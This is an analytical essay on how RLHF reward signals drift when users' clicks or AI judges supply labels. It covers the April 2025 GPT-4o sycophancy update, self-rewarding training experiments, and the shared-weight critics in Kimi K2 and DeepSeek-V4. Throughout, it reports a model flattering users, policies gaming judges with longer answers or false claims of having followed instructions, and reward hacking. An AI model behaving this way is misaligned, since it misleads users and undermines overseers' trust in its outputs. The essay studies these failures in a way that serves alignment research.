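In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is an early assessment, so how much the clicks contributed is uncertain.

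According to an earlier OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company uses signals such as thumbs-up clicks to teach its models how to apply the principles in its Model Spec. How a model applies a principle such as "be supportive" therefore depends partly on which responses please users at the moment they click. OpenAI concluded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

OpenAI describes a single update, in which the reward changed because the company changed what went into it. It doesn't say that users' standards changed over time, or that it retrained a reward model on the flattering responses, so this episode does not document a retrained judge drifting.

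People did disagree about the same model in this episode. Users in small A/B tests seemed to like the update, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, a decision it later described as wrong. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

Users' clicks may also be easier to exploit than annotators' labels. Users rate answers about their own lives, plans or opinions, whereas annotators usually have instructions and no personal stake. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference. They accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment provides much evidence about training on annotators' labels.

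### Why asking again may not help

Asking labellers again can fail to correct for a shift in their standards, as Carroll and colleagues explain. In their model, an AI system's actions can change a person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers beliefs, moods and preferences. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so anyone judging whether a policy is good must first choose whether to use the person's ratings from before the interaction or after it.

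They liken standard RLHF for language models to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does and $\theta_H$ is the person's state at the end. Labellers compare responses after reading them, so the person who gives the score is the one the response has already flattered or misinformed. If developers survey Bob after the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, and retrain the judge on his answers, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

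OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction helps with one part of this problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that shows clickbait because it optimizes only one step ahead and doesn't account for the later loss of trust. Optimizing further ahead accounts for that loss, but it also gives the system more time to change what people want.

They propose a cautious test that avoids choosing one state. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every state $\theta$ the person could end up in,

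$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ does nothing. A developer could adapt this to repeated rounds by putting the previous policy in place of inaction. Suppose a new policy gives sources for its claims. By the labellers' round-one standard it scores 6 against the old policy's 5, and by their round-four standard it scores 7 against 4. The standard has moved, but both versions favour the new policy. Now suppose it hedges everywhere instead, and scores 3 against 5 by the old standard and 6 against 4 by the new one. Here the result depends on which standard counts, and the developer should find out why it moved.

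The test is so strict that in Bob's case only doing nothing passes it. All of this is theory with invented examples, so it can't show how often or how far labellers' standards move in practice.

### Learning or being led

Labellers' first opinions are often bad, so freezing them would be a poor solution. The two EvalGen participants who graded outputs before writing criteria both found this order useful, and one who hadn't done so said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Teachers revise their marking schemes as they discover which mistakes students make. Carroll and colleagues add that some AI systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to change people. Their unanimity test would block some of these improvements, since a person who has discovered that an old standard was mistaken will disagree with it.

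The change should be judged by whether people would endorse it on reflection, meaning they would still accept it after learning the relevant facts, comparing the old and new standards side by side, and hearing how the change came about. A preference that the system has merely shifted might not pass this test. Asking people whether they endorse their new opinions isn't enough, because Bob would endorse his too. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can fit a story of harmful influence or one of welcome influence, so ratings alone may never show which occurred.

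Varying what labellers see would give better evidence. Suppose labellers pick the hedged answer in 30% of a set of pairs about settled facts. Half of them then spend two months labelling a policy that hedges constantly, and the other half a policy that rarely hedges. Afterwards, everyone judges a new set of similar pairs, so nobody can repeat an old answer just to stay consistent. If both groups pick the hedged answer 20% of the time, they have probably learned something about hedging that doesn't depend on which policy they read. If the first group picks it 45% of the time and the second 20%, each has moved towards its own policy.

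Even that split could be innocent, since the two groups saw different failures and may have learned different true things from them. The developer could let each group read the other's examples and reasons, with enough time and sources to check the facts. Labellers who had learned something should move closer together, and those the policy had misled should correct themselves. The developer could also show the reasons to newcomers who have never read either policy's output. If the newcomers find the reasons convincing after checking the facts, the new standard has support from people the policy could not have influenced.

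## When AI supplies the labels

A policy may shift human labellers' standards, but they also bring their own views of what makes a good answer. An AI labeller relies only on what it learned in training. If it retrains on its own labels, each round adds new responses and labels but no new information about what people want.

Information theory makes this precise. Let $H$ be what people want, $W$ the weights of the policy and the labeller before a round, and $D$ the responses and labels that the round produces. If no person takes part, $D$ can depend on $H$ only through $W$, so

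$$I(D;H)\le I(W;H),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The policy may write ten thousand new answers about boiling points, and the labeller may compare them all. If the labeller can't distinguish needless hedging from useful hedging, its ten thousand labels won't teach a judge to do so.

AI labels can still improve a judge. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about honesty and politeness, and its labels can transfer some of that information to a judge that has less of it. Having the labeller reason before it answers, or averaging several of its verdicts, can also produce better labels from the same model. And a model may detect a mistake when prompted to check for it, even if it still makes that mistake when writing. But all these gains draw on information already present in the models used in the training loop.

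### Fixed and updated labellers

Suppose an AI labeller that is never retrained overrates hedging phrases by 0.1 points. A judge trained on its labels learns roughly that bias in round one and the same bias in round two, because the labeller hasn't changed. More rounds won't remove the bias or increase it, as with the gold judge in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

If the labeller is trained on its own labels, its bias in one round enters the training data for the next and may grow. The same can happen more slowly when a developer uses each new release of its model as the labeller, if the previous labeller's labels helped train that release. Some systems use one network as both policy and labeller, which creates additional problems.

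### How a small bias could grow

A simple formula shows how much human labelling it might take to stop this growth. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of any real system. Let $j$ be the judge's excess weight on hedging phrases, meaning the points it gives them beyond what they deserve. Let $g$ be the growth in that excess per round when the judge learns from its own verdicts, $a$ the share of labels that come from people, and $h$ the people's own excess weight. Then

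$$j_{\text{next}}=(1-a)(1+g)\,j+a\,h.$$

The table starts from $j=0.10$ and assumes that $g=0.25$.

| Human share of labels | Excess after five rounds, unbiased people ($h=0$) | Level at which the excess settles if $h=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | keeps growing |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | keeps growing |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

If the human labelers are unbiased, the excess shrinks only when $(1-a)(1+g)$ is below one, which requires $a$ to exceed $g/(1+g)$. That threshold is 0.2 here, so a developer who mixes in 10% human labels slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

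The last column is more worrying. When people have a small bias of their own, the excess settles at

$$j^*=\frac{a\,h}{1-(1-a)(1+g)}.$$

With 30% human labels and a human bias of $h=0.1$, the judge's bias levels off at 0.24, more than twice the human bias. The human labels stop the bias from growing indefinitely, but the AI labels still amplify the human error.

The share of human labels needed depends on $g$, which developers have to measure. If $g$ were 0.05, human labels would need to make up only about 5% of the total, and if it were 1, they would need to make up half. If $g$ were negative, the judge's excess would shrink without any human labels. To estimate $g$, a developer could run one round without human labels and compare the judge's scores before and after on pairs of answers that differ only in a hedging phrase. If the judge's extra credit for the phrase exceeds what people outside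 the loop think it deserves by 0.10 before the round and 0.125 after, then $g$ is 0.25 for that round. $g$ may not stay constant, and the formula also assumes that a human label has the same effect as an AI label, which may be false if developers save human labels for the hardest cases.

### Why self-labelling might amplify a bias

The way a labeller records its verdicts can make its bias grow. Suppose a judge scores hedged answers 0.4 points above plain ones, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 60% chance of winning. If it samples each label from that probability, hedged answers win about 60 of 100 such pairs, and a judge retrained on the labels will again predict 60%. But if it always names the higher-scoring answer as the winner, hedged answers win all 100 pairs, and retraining pushes the prediction towards 100% without any new reason to prefer hedging. *Constitutional AI* (Bai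 et al.) avoids this problem by using the labelling model's probabilities as labels.

*Self-preference bias* may be another source. An AI judge has this bias if it rates its own text above text by others that people judge equally good. A judge that prefers its own answers because they are better isn't biased, so testing for this bias requires human verdicts or known correct answers.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated why models favour their own outputs. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models more often than chance. When fine-tuned to recognise their own summaries better, models also favoured them more, which suggests that recognition contributes to the bias.

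*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offers a simpler explanation based on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. The models tested gave low-perplexity text higher scores than human raters did, whether or not the models had written it. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for low-perplexity text would look like a preference for its own writing.

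The two explanations are compatible, since a model may recognise its own text partly by how familiar it is. But the familiarity explanation covers more cases, and it implies that a different labeller helps only if different text is familiar to it. It also suggests that the bias could compound, because a labeller that trains on the policy's latest answers, unlike a fixed one, will be more familiar with similar answers in the next round.

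### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model labeled its own answers. The team first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model wrote the grading examples itself, but the team kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as humans had.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and gave each answer three scores out of five. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. The model then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

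| Training so far | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 65.1% | – | – |
| Plus grading examples | 78.7% | 9.94% | 1,092 |
| Plus one round of self-labelling | 80.4% | 15.38% | 1,552 |
| Plus two rounds | 81.7% | 20.44% | 2,552 |

Two rounds of self-labelling raised agreement with human rankings by 3.0 points, although the model received no further human labels. This counts against the idea that self-labelling always makes a judge worse. However, the grading examples, which were filtered using human rankings, added 13.6 points. The rankings also covered answers that people had written, not the policy's latest answers, where new blind spots are most likely. In the second round, the highest scores, which determine the winners in training, became slightly less reliable, as the share of top-scoring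 answers that people had also ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

The doubling of the win rate is hard to interpret because GPT-4 was the evaluator and the answers had more than doubled in length. In their own blind comparisons on 50 instructions, Yuan and colleagues also found that later versions did better. But accuracy fell over the two rounds on tests with correct answers, from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The researchers called their results preliminary, noted the increase in length and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

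Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried the same approach on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three rounds, its win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, much like in the earlier experiment. Its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the evaluator's preference for long answers, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%, while the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. So most of the apparent improvement after three rounds came from longer answers.

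The growth in length doesn't measure $g$, which is a property of the judge, not the policy. A policy can keep writing longer answers because it has had more training, even if the judge's bias towards length never changes.

### When the labels are close to random

Zhou and colleagues also found that the labels themselves were unreliable. DPO gives a policy a second, implicit way to score a response:

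$$r(y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. This measures how much more probable training has made the response. They compared it with the scores that the same model gave when prompted to grade, using the plain Mistral-7B. The two methods picked different winners in 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as two coin flips would. On a benchmark of preference pairs with known labels, the prompted grader was right only about half the time for this model and about 60% of the time for the Instruct version.

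In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by contrast, the larger Llama 2 agreed with people on about four pairs in five. Self-labelling probably needs a model that already judges well. Even then, the grading prompt matters a lot. Before it trained on any grading examples, the same model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with one prompt and 26.6% with another.

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested how such unreliable labels affect later rounds. They used models of about 7 billion parameters and scored responses with the implicit DPO reward, since prompted grading had done worse. For comparison, they trained policies on labels from an outside reward model, aided by the correct answers to training questions that resembled the test questions. The table includes a similar comparison by Zhou and colleagues, whose outside reward model had no such help. The Llama rows show average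 accuracy on five tests with known answers, and the Mistral rows the length-controlled win rate.

| Policy | Labeller | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | itself | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | – |
| Llama 2 | outside model with answers | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 | – |
| Llama 3 | itself | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 |
| Llama 3 | outside model with answers | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 | – |
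| Mistral-7B | itself | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Mistral-7B | outside model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |

In all three comparisons, the policy with an outside labeller finished ahead. The Llama results overstate the value of an outside AI labeller, because the correct answers are also outside information. The Mistral comparison is less affected by this problem. Llama 3's accuracy kept falling under its own labels, reaching 68.59 after five rounds, nearly 12 points below where it started.

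These declines could come from almost random labels rather than the kind of bias in the formula above. Such labels can damage a policy without pushing it in any consistent direction. The steady growth in answer length is better evidence of a consistent bias. More careful labelling might reduce the random errors without reducing the bias.

### Using agreement as a filter

If random errors are the problem, a model can look for them by checking whether it gives the same verdict twice. CREAM has the current policy and the previous round's policy each rank five responses to a prompt. The share of pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all prompts, is the consistency rate $C$. If $P$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the labelled winner, the loss is

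$$-C\log P-(1-C)\log(1-P).$$

This is lowest at $P=C$. With a consistency rate of 0.6, training no longer rewards the model for assigning its labels a probability above 0.6, which removes much of the overconfidence that comes from labeling one response as the outright winner.

The correction worked well over five rounds. Llama 3 peaked at 83.65 in the third round and ended at 82.73, against 68.59 without it. Accuracy rose even in the first round, which is puzzling because the average consistency rate was 0.39, so the loss gave more weight to the reversed labels than to the original ones. Wang, He and colleagues consider the low rate acceptable, but it suggests that something besides better labels contributed to that round's gain.

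In the second round, the average rate was 0.92, meaning the two versions now agreed on almost everything. But one had trained on labels from the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. If both favour needless hedging, $C$ will be close to one, and the policy will train on that preference at nearly full strength. In one round of training, the researchers measured agreement with the outside reward model instead of with the previous version. Llama 2's average accuracy rose from 48.8 to 50.2, while Llama 3's hardly changed.

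Zhou and colleagues compare two judges inside the same model, a prompted grader and the implicit DPO reward, rather than two versions of the model. Their method trains the two judges to agree and uses only the pairs on which they do. It raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.81% to 24.92% in three rounds, compared with 15.91% with an outside reward model. Of these experiments, this is the best evidence that a loop can improve a model considerably by making better use of information already in the model.

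But people supplied part of the correction. Zhou and colleagues knew that AI judges tend to favour long answers, so they subtracted points for length from the third round onwards, or from the second with the Instruct model. Without this penalty, the third round reached 23.44% instead of 24.92%, so the penalty explains only a small part of the gain. But comparing the two judges' verdicts couldn't have revealed a preference for length that both shared. Researchers would have no such penalty to add for hedging, or for a habit nobody has noticed yet.

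### Treating the newer answer as the better one

Another way to do without human labels is to assume that training improves the policy. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, keep the judge and policy as separate models and retrain both without any new human labels. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the current judge scores them, and the policy trains on the resulting preferences with DPO.
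2. The judge compares answers from several saved versions of the new policy with the old policy's answers. The version that wins most often becomes the new policy, and the process stops if it wins less than 60% of the time.
3. The old and new policies answer another set of prompts. The method labels the new policy's answer as the better one in each pair, without anyone comparing them.
4. The old judge scores both answers, and a filter discards the pair if the new answer scores much lower. The judge then retrains on the remaining pairs, mixed with preferences from the first step.

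The label in step 3 is correct when people would prefer the newer answer. If the update improved 70% of answers and made the rest worse, 70% of the labels are correct, which may be enough to teach the judge something useful. But overoptimisation can make most of the newer answers worse, and then most of the labels are wrong.

The filter is unlikely to catch this because it relies on the old judge. Suppose that judge wrongly gives a needlessly hedged answer 3 points and the plain "100 °C" 1 point, and that the filter discards pairs in which the newer answer scores at least 1 point lower. If training moves the policy from plain to hedged, the newer answer scores 2 points higher, so the filter keeps the pair and the judge learns to favour hedging even more. If the policy instead moves from hedged to plain, the newer answer is better but scores 2 points lower, so the filter discards a pair that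 could have corrected the judge. The filter can remove random failures in the policy's answers, but it removes the wrong pairs where the judge is consistently mistaken.

Choosing the policy in step 2 has the same weakness. Meta's reward model overrated version 12 of the company's chat model, so that version would have easily passed a 60% threshold, and its answers would have become the preferred examples for the next judge.

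Even so, two iterations of the method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 23.1% to 54.1%, while three iterations of DPO with a fixed judge reached 47.2%. When Shi and colleagues left out the before-and-after pairs, the policy's win rate dropped by 6.3 points. A different policy, Mistral-7B, reached 46.8% when trained with the updated judge and 42.0% with the original, which makes it less likely that the judge had merely adapted to the policy it was trained alongside.

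All these win rates come from GPT-4's verdicts. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs with known labels, is a separate check.

| Category | Original judge | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| Average | 84.7 | 85.8 | 87.0 |

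The whole net gain came from reasoning, since the changes in the other three categories canceled out. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy was already strong at reasoning, so its newer reasoning answers made better training data. This explanation fits the argument about step 3 and implies that the method may help least with instructions such as "acknowledge uncertainty", where it's harder to tell whether a change in the policy is an improvement.

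Restarting the judge from its original weights in each iteration probably limits drift, because the judge doesn't directly inherit every earlier change. Old errors can still return through the policies' answers. Two iterations are too few to show whether the restarts would keep limiting drift, and Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the process continues indefinitely.

### What the theory guarantees

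There is also a theoretical case for self-labelling. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain why these loops often improve instead of collapsing. They study a policy whose reward for a response is the log-probability that it already gives that response:

$$r_t(y)=\log\pi_t(y).$$

Using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the next policy is proportional to

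$$\pi_t(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\lambda}=\pi_t(y)^{1+1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If the policy starts by giving two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more probable answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

This can improve accuracy without any new information. Suppose each question has two possible answers like these, and the policy initially favours the correct one on 70% of questions. At first it answers correctly 54% of the time. After three rounds it is correct about 68% of the time, because it nearly always gives the answer it initially favoured. But on the other 30% of questions, its accuracy falls from 40% to 4%. Fresh samples then contain few correct answers to those questions for a better labeller to reward later.

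Fu and colleagues' main theorem concerns this growing confidence. Let $y_T^*$ be the response that the policy finds most probable after $T$ rounds. The share of prompts on which the policy gives this response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+q^{(T-1)/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

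Here $n$ is the number of samples per round, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy assigns to its most likely response on any prompt in any round. The smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely responses is $\gamma$. The term $\kappa_0$ captures the effect of the initial policy, and is the average of one divided by the probability that this policy assigns to its most likely response.

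This bound doesn't depend on what people want. A policy that is 99.9% confident in hedging on every settled fact satisfies it as well as one that always gives the plain answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they describe the process as self-correction and as a safeguard against a model amplifying its own biases. The theorem doesn't support that description, because it shows that the policy becomes confident in the answer it already favours, which strengthens any bias reflected in that answer.

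The theorem also supports a smaller benefit from repeated rounds than Fu and colleagues claim. Going from one round to infinitely many reduces the bound by half at most. As they emphasise, the second term in the brackets, which carries the effect of a poor start, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But they define $c$ as a minimum that includes the initial policy, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the second term can never be larger than the first.

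The theory's reward also differs from that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model graded answers against written criteria after training on examples that agreed with human rankings. Those grades can reflect knowledge about quality that a response's probability doesn't. The theory is closer to the self-labelling runs in *CREAM*, which scored responses by how much more probable training had made them. Llama 2 lost nine points of accuracy in two rounds of those runs, which is consistent with the theorem because it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

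## When judge and policy share weights or training data

Self-labelling has spread beyond experiments on small open models. The Chinese AI companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both describe large models that judge their own answers during training. This greatly reduces labelling work, and the judge may improve as the policy gains knowledge. But if judge and policy share weights, every update to the policy also changes the judge, so its standards can shift in a round when nobody has labelled anything. Training data can also link the two, when one is trained on text written by the other or by a related model.

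### How updating the policy changes the judge

Suppose a single set of weights, $\theta$, both writes responses and scores them. A policy update with step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta\nabla_\theta J$, where $\nabla_\theta J$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The score of any response $y$ then changes by roughly

$$r_{\theta+\eta\nabla J}(y)-r_\theta(y)\;\approx\;\eta\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\cdot\nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

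If the judge has its own weights, updating the policy doesn't change the judge's scores until someone retrains the judge. Gauthier and colleagues' steering term also describes a policy's influence on its judge, but that influence acts only through new training data. With shared weights, the policy can influence the judge without new training data.

The effect can help or harm. Learning to solve a harder kind of problem may change the weights in a way that also helps the judge spot wrong solutions. But if the policy learns to hedge, the same change may make hedged answers more probable to the judge and raise their scores, so the next update favours hedging even more. This is a realistic worry because AI judges tend to prefer text to which they assign high probability. A large network may use mostly different weights for the two jobs, in which case the effect would be small. A developer could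 measure it by saving the model at several points in training and having each version grade the same answers.

### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes having the model vote on its own answers to open-ended questions and using the result as feedback in training. On RewardBench, the model scored 87.0 with a single vote and 89.6 with the majority of six.

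Voting reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a model picks the right answer to a particular comparison 70% of the time, a majority of five independent votes is right 84% of the time. If it picks the right answer only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Yifan Bai, Yiping Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system built by Moonshot. For tasks such as creative writing, the model writes several answers, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs using *rubrics*, or written grading criteria. Some rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, and others are meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot's data team wrote a third set for particular instructions. Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but the critic has some freedom to weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors".

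Moonshot first used preference data to train K2 as a critic. During reinforcement learning, it keeps updating the critic on K2's latest answers to tasks with checkable results, so that the critic "continuously recalibrates its evaluation standards in lockstep with the policy's evolution". This is correction if the checkable results move the critic's standards closer to what people want, but shared drift if the standards only follow the policy.

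On its website, Kimi describes a model that "acts as its own critic", but the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* doesn't specify whether the critic and the policy share one set of weights or are two copies trained separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that DeepSeek dropped its separate reward models and that the policy network itself now grades answers to tasks that are hard to verify.

| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
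|---|---|---|
| Judge of open-ended answers | K2 acting as critic, with weight sharing unspecified | the policy network |
| How the judging role learns | preference data, then continuous updates during reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning on judging itself, alongside ordinary tasks |
| Human contribution | some of the rubrics, and possibly the preference data | a "minimal set" of annotations |
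| Stated use of checkable tasks | reward the policy and update the critic | reward the policy |

DeepSeek trains specialist models for different domains, then combines more than ten of them into one. The final model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This step replaced a stage of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's previous recipe, and it involves no judge. If a specialist had settled on a mistaken reading that its own judging role also accepted, the final model would copy the reading as part of the specialist's normal behaviour.

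Both companies tested their finished models. DeepSeek had annotators do a blind comparison of its model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks. DeepSeek's model won or tied 63% of the time, but was slightly behind on following instructions. On Moonshot's own set of open-ended Chinese tasks, K2 beat a version of ChatGPT 65.4% of the time and lost 17.0% of the time.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the model stayed accurate as a judge. In describing the method, neither company reports how often the judge agreed with people at the beginning and end of training, or how its scores for a fixed set of answers changed. They also don't compare it with a frozen judge or with a separate judge trained on the same data. DeepSeek calls its scoring "highly robust" but gives no measurement of the judge's robustness alongside the claim.

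### What checkable tasks can teach a critic

Moonshot's case for its critic depends on the idea that training it on the results of checkable tasks will also make it better at judging essays and advice. K2's checkable tasks include maths problems, logic puzzles such as Sudoku, and programs with unit tests.

This seems likely for some skills. A critic that has learned to find false steps in proofs may also find them in arguments about economics. But the results carry little information about other qualities. A program that checks only the final answer will accept both "100 °C" and "It may be around 100 °C, though I can't be certain", so the critic gets no evidence that the hedge was unnecessary.

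The critic could also learn to penalise hedging rather than error. Suppose K2 answers 1,000 checkable questions. It gives plain answers to 800 and gets 90% of them right, and it hedges on the other 200 and gets 40% right. The critic can then predict the checker's verdicts fairly well by marking down hedged answers. If it applies that rule to a question nobody can settle, it will favour a confident guess over an honest admission of doubt. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because every label is correct.

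The judge that Shi and colleagues retrained without human labels was similarly limited, as its entire net gain on RewardBench came from the reasoning category. Moonshot could test whether updates from checkable tasks improve its critic's judgment of open-ended answers by comparing the critic's agreement with people on those answers with and without the updates.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

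An answer can also influence a judge by what it claims about itself. Moonshot saw a risk that models would falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes an extra check for such claims. Code checks requirements such as length, and a language model judges those that need interpretation.

Rules can limit the reward for a false claim. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses a mixture of rubric grades and rules to train a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent. In one kind of task, the model predicts what a terminal will display after a command. Developers can compare that prediction with real terminal output instead of relying on how convincing it looks.

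To see why a mixture helps, suppose the reward averages a rubric judge's grade and a rule's score, both out of ten. A wrong prediction with a boast about its accuracy gets 9 from the judge and 0 from the rule, averaging 4.5. A correct prediction without the boast gets 8 and 10, averaging 9. The policy therefore gains more by being right than by boasting. But if adding the boast to the correct prediction raises its rubric grade to 9, the average rises to 9.5, so the policy still has a reason to boast once it is right, unless a rule also penalizes boasting.

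### One adapter for writing and judging code

The clearest measurements of how shared weights affect a policy come from a small experiment by Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, to solve short Python problems. They froze the original weights and trained only an *adapter*, a set of added weights amounting to about 1% of the total.

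In the first condition, the model wrote four to eight programs per problem, and an algorithm called GRPO reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The score was the share of unit tests passed, minus a penalty for errors such as crashes. In the second condition, the model also trained on programs it had already written, learning to choose the better of two and to repair those that had failed. Both tasks updated the same adapter the model used to write code.

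The model trained on 311 problems. HumanEval, a separate benchmark of 164 problems, tested whether any improvement carried over.

| Model | Pass rate in training | HumanEval, single attempt | KL divergence | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 79.6% | – | – |
| Unit tests only, iteration 4 | 64.9% | 81.6% | 0.0023 | about 180 |
| Unit tests only, iteration 5 | 67.2% | 79.6% | 0.0024 | about 180 |
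| With judging and repair, iteration 1 | 59.3% | 79.9% | 0.0003 | 185 |
| With judging and repair, iteration 5 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 0.0822 | 95 |
| With judging and repair, iteration 6 | 69.6% | 77.4% | 0.0957 | 86 |

At iteration 5, the model that also learned judging and repair had moved 34 times as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, as the model that did not, even though its KL penalty was stronger. Its programs had shrunk by about half. Its pass rate in training kept rising, but its HumanEval score fell below its starting value.

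The KL figures are probably averages per token, as is usual for GRPO, so they aren't comparable with the totals of 100 or 200 nats in earlier experiments. If so, the drift per program at iteration 5 was about 7.8 nats, compared with 0.4 nats for the other model. This ratio of about 18 is still large, though it is smaller than the per-token ratio because the programs had become shorter.

The difference on HumanEval is much less certain. It is about four problems out of 164, and Batjargal and Tomuro trained each model only once. They don't claim it is statistically significant.

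It's also unclear which part of the extra training caused the drift. Repair had twenty times the weight of judging, and when the model had no working program of its own to learn from, it learned from the benchmark's reference solution. Those solutions are short, which could explain much of the shrinkage. The second condition also had more training steps. A run with the same number of steps but no judging or repair would have helped separate these causes.

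In a shorter preliminary test, heavier extra training went with more drift. After three iterations, the KL divergence was 0.0011 with unit tests alone, 0.0136 with light extra training and 0.0941 with heavier extra training. The heavier setting also had a weaker KL penalty, so the extra training may not explain all of the difference.

The experiment shows that teaching one adapter a second job can change how it does the first. It does not show a judge drifting, because the reward came only from unit tests, never from the model's own judgements. The reported results include how often the model repaired failed programs (4 of 34 before training and 3 of 36 at the end), but not how often it chose the better of two programs. In a system like DeepSeek-V4's, where the judge's scores do set the reward, learning to write could also interfere with judging.

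Batjargal and Tomuro suggest, but haven't tested, giving the policy and the judge separate adapters on the same frozen model. This would stop an update to the policy from changing the judge directly, but both would still depend on the same original weights, so they could share any bias the model had before training. Interference might be milder in Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V4, which have a trillion or more parameters, but nobody has published the comparison.

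### A judge that reads the policy's hidden states

Some methods keep separate weights but give the judge access to the policy's internal activations. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called R2M, a reward model that takes in the policy's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. These states change as the policy trains, so the judge can adapt without full retraining.

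This also means that identical text can get different scores in different rounds. The score has the form $r(y,h_\theta(y))$, where $h_\theta(y)$ stands for the hidden states, so a change in the policy's weights can alter the score of "100 °C". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces word choices, so it doesn't directly train a policy to produce hidden states that score well. But the states still change with every update, and the judge has to score states that may have been absent from its training data.

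Wang, Wu and colleagues, who have a competing method, tested R2M on a 4-billion-parameter policy. The policy's length-controlled win rate barely changed, from 51.7% to 52.0%, but its score on Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, rose from 30.2% to 32.6%. Another AI model judged the answers.

### A judge that learns from its own scores

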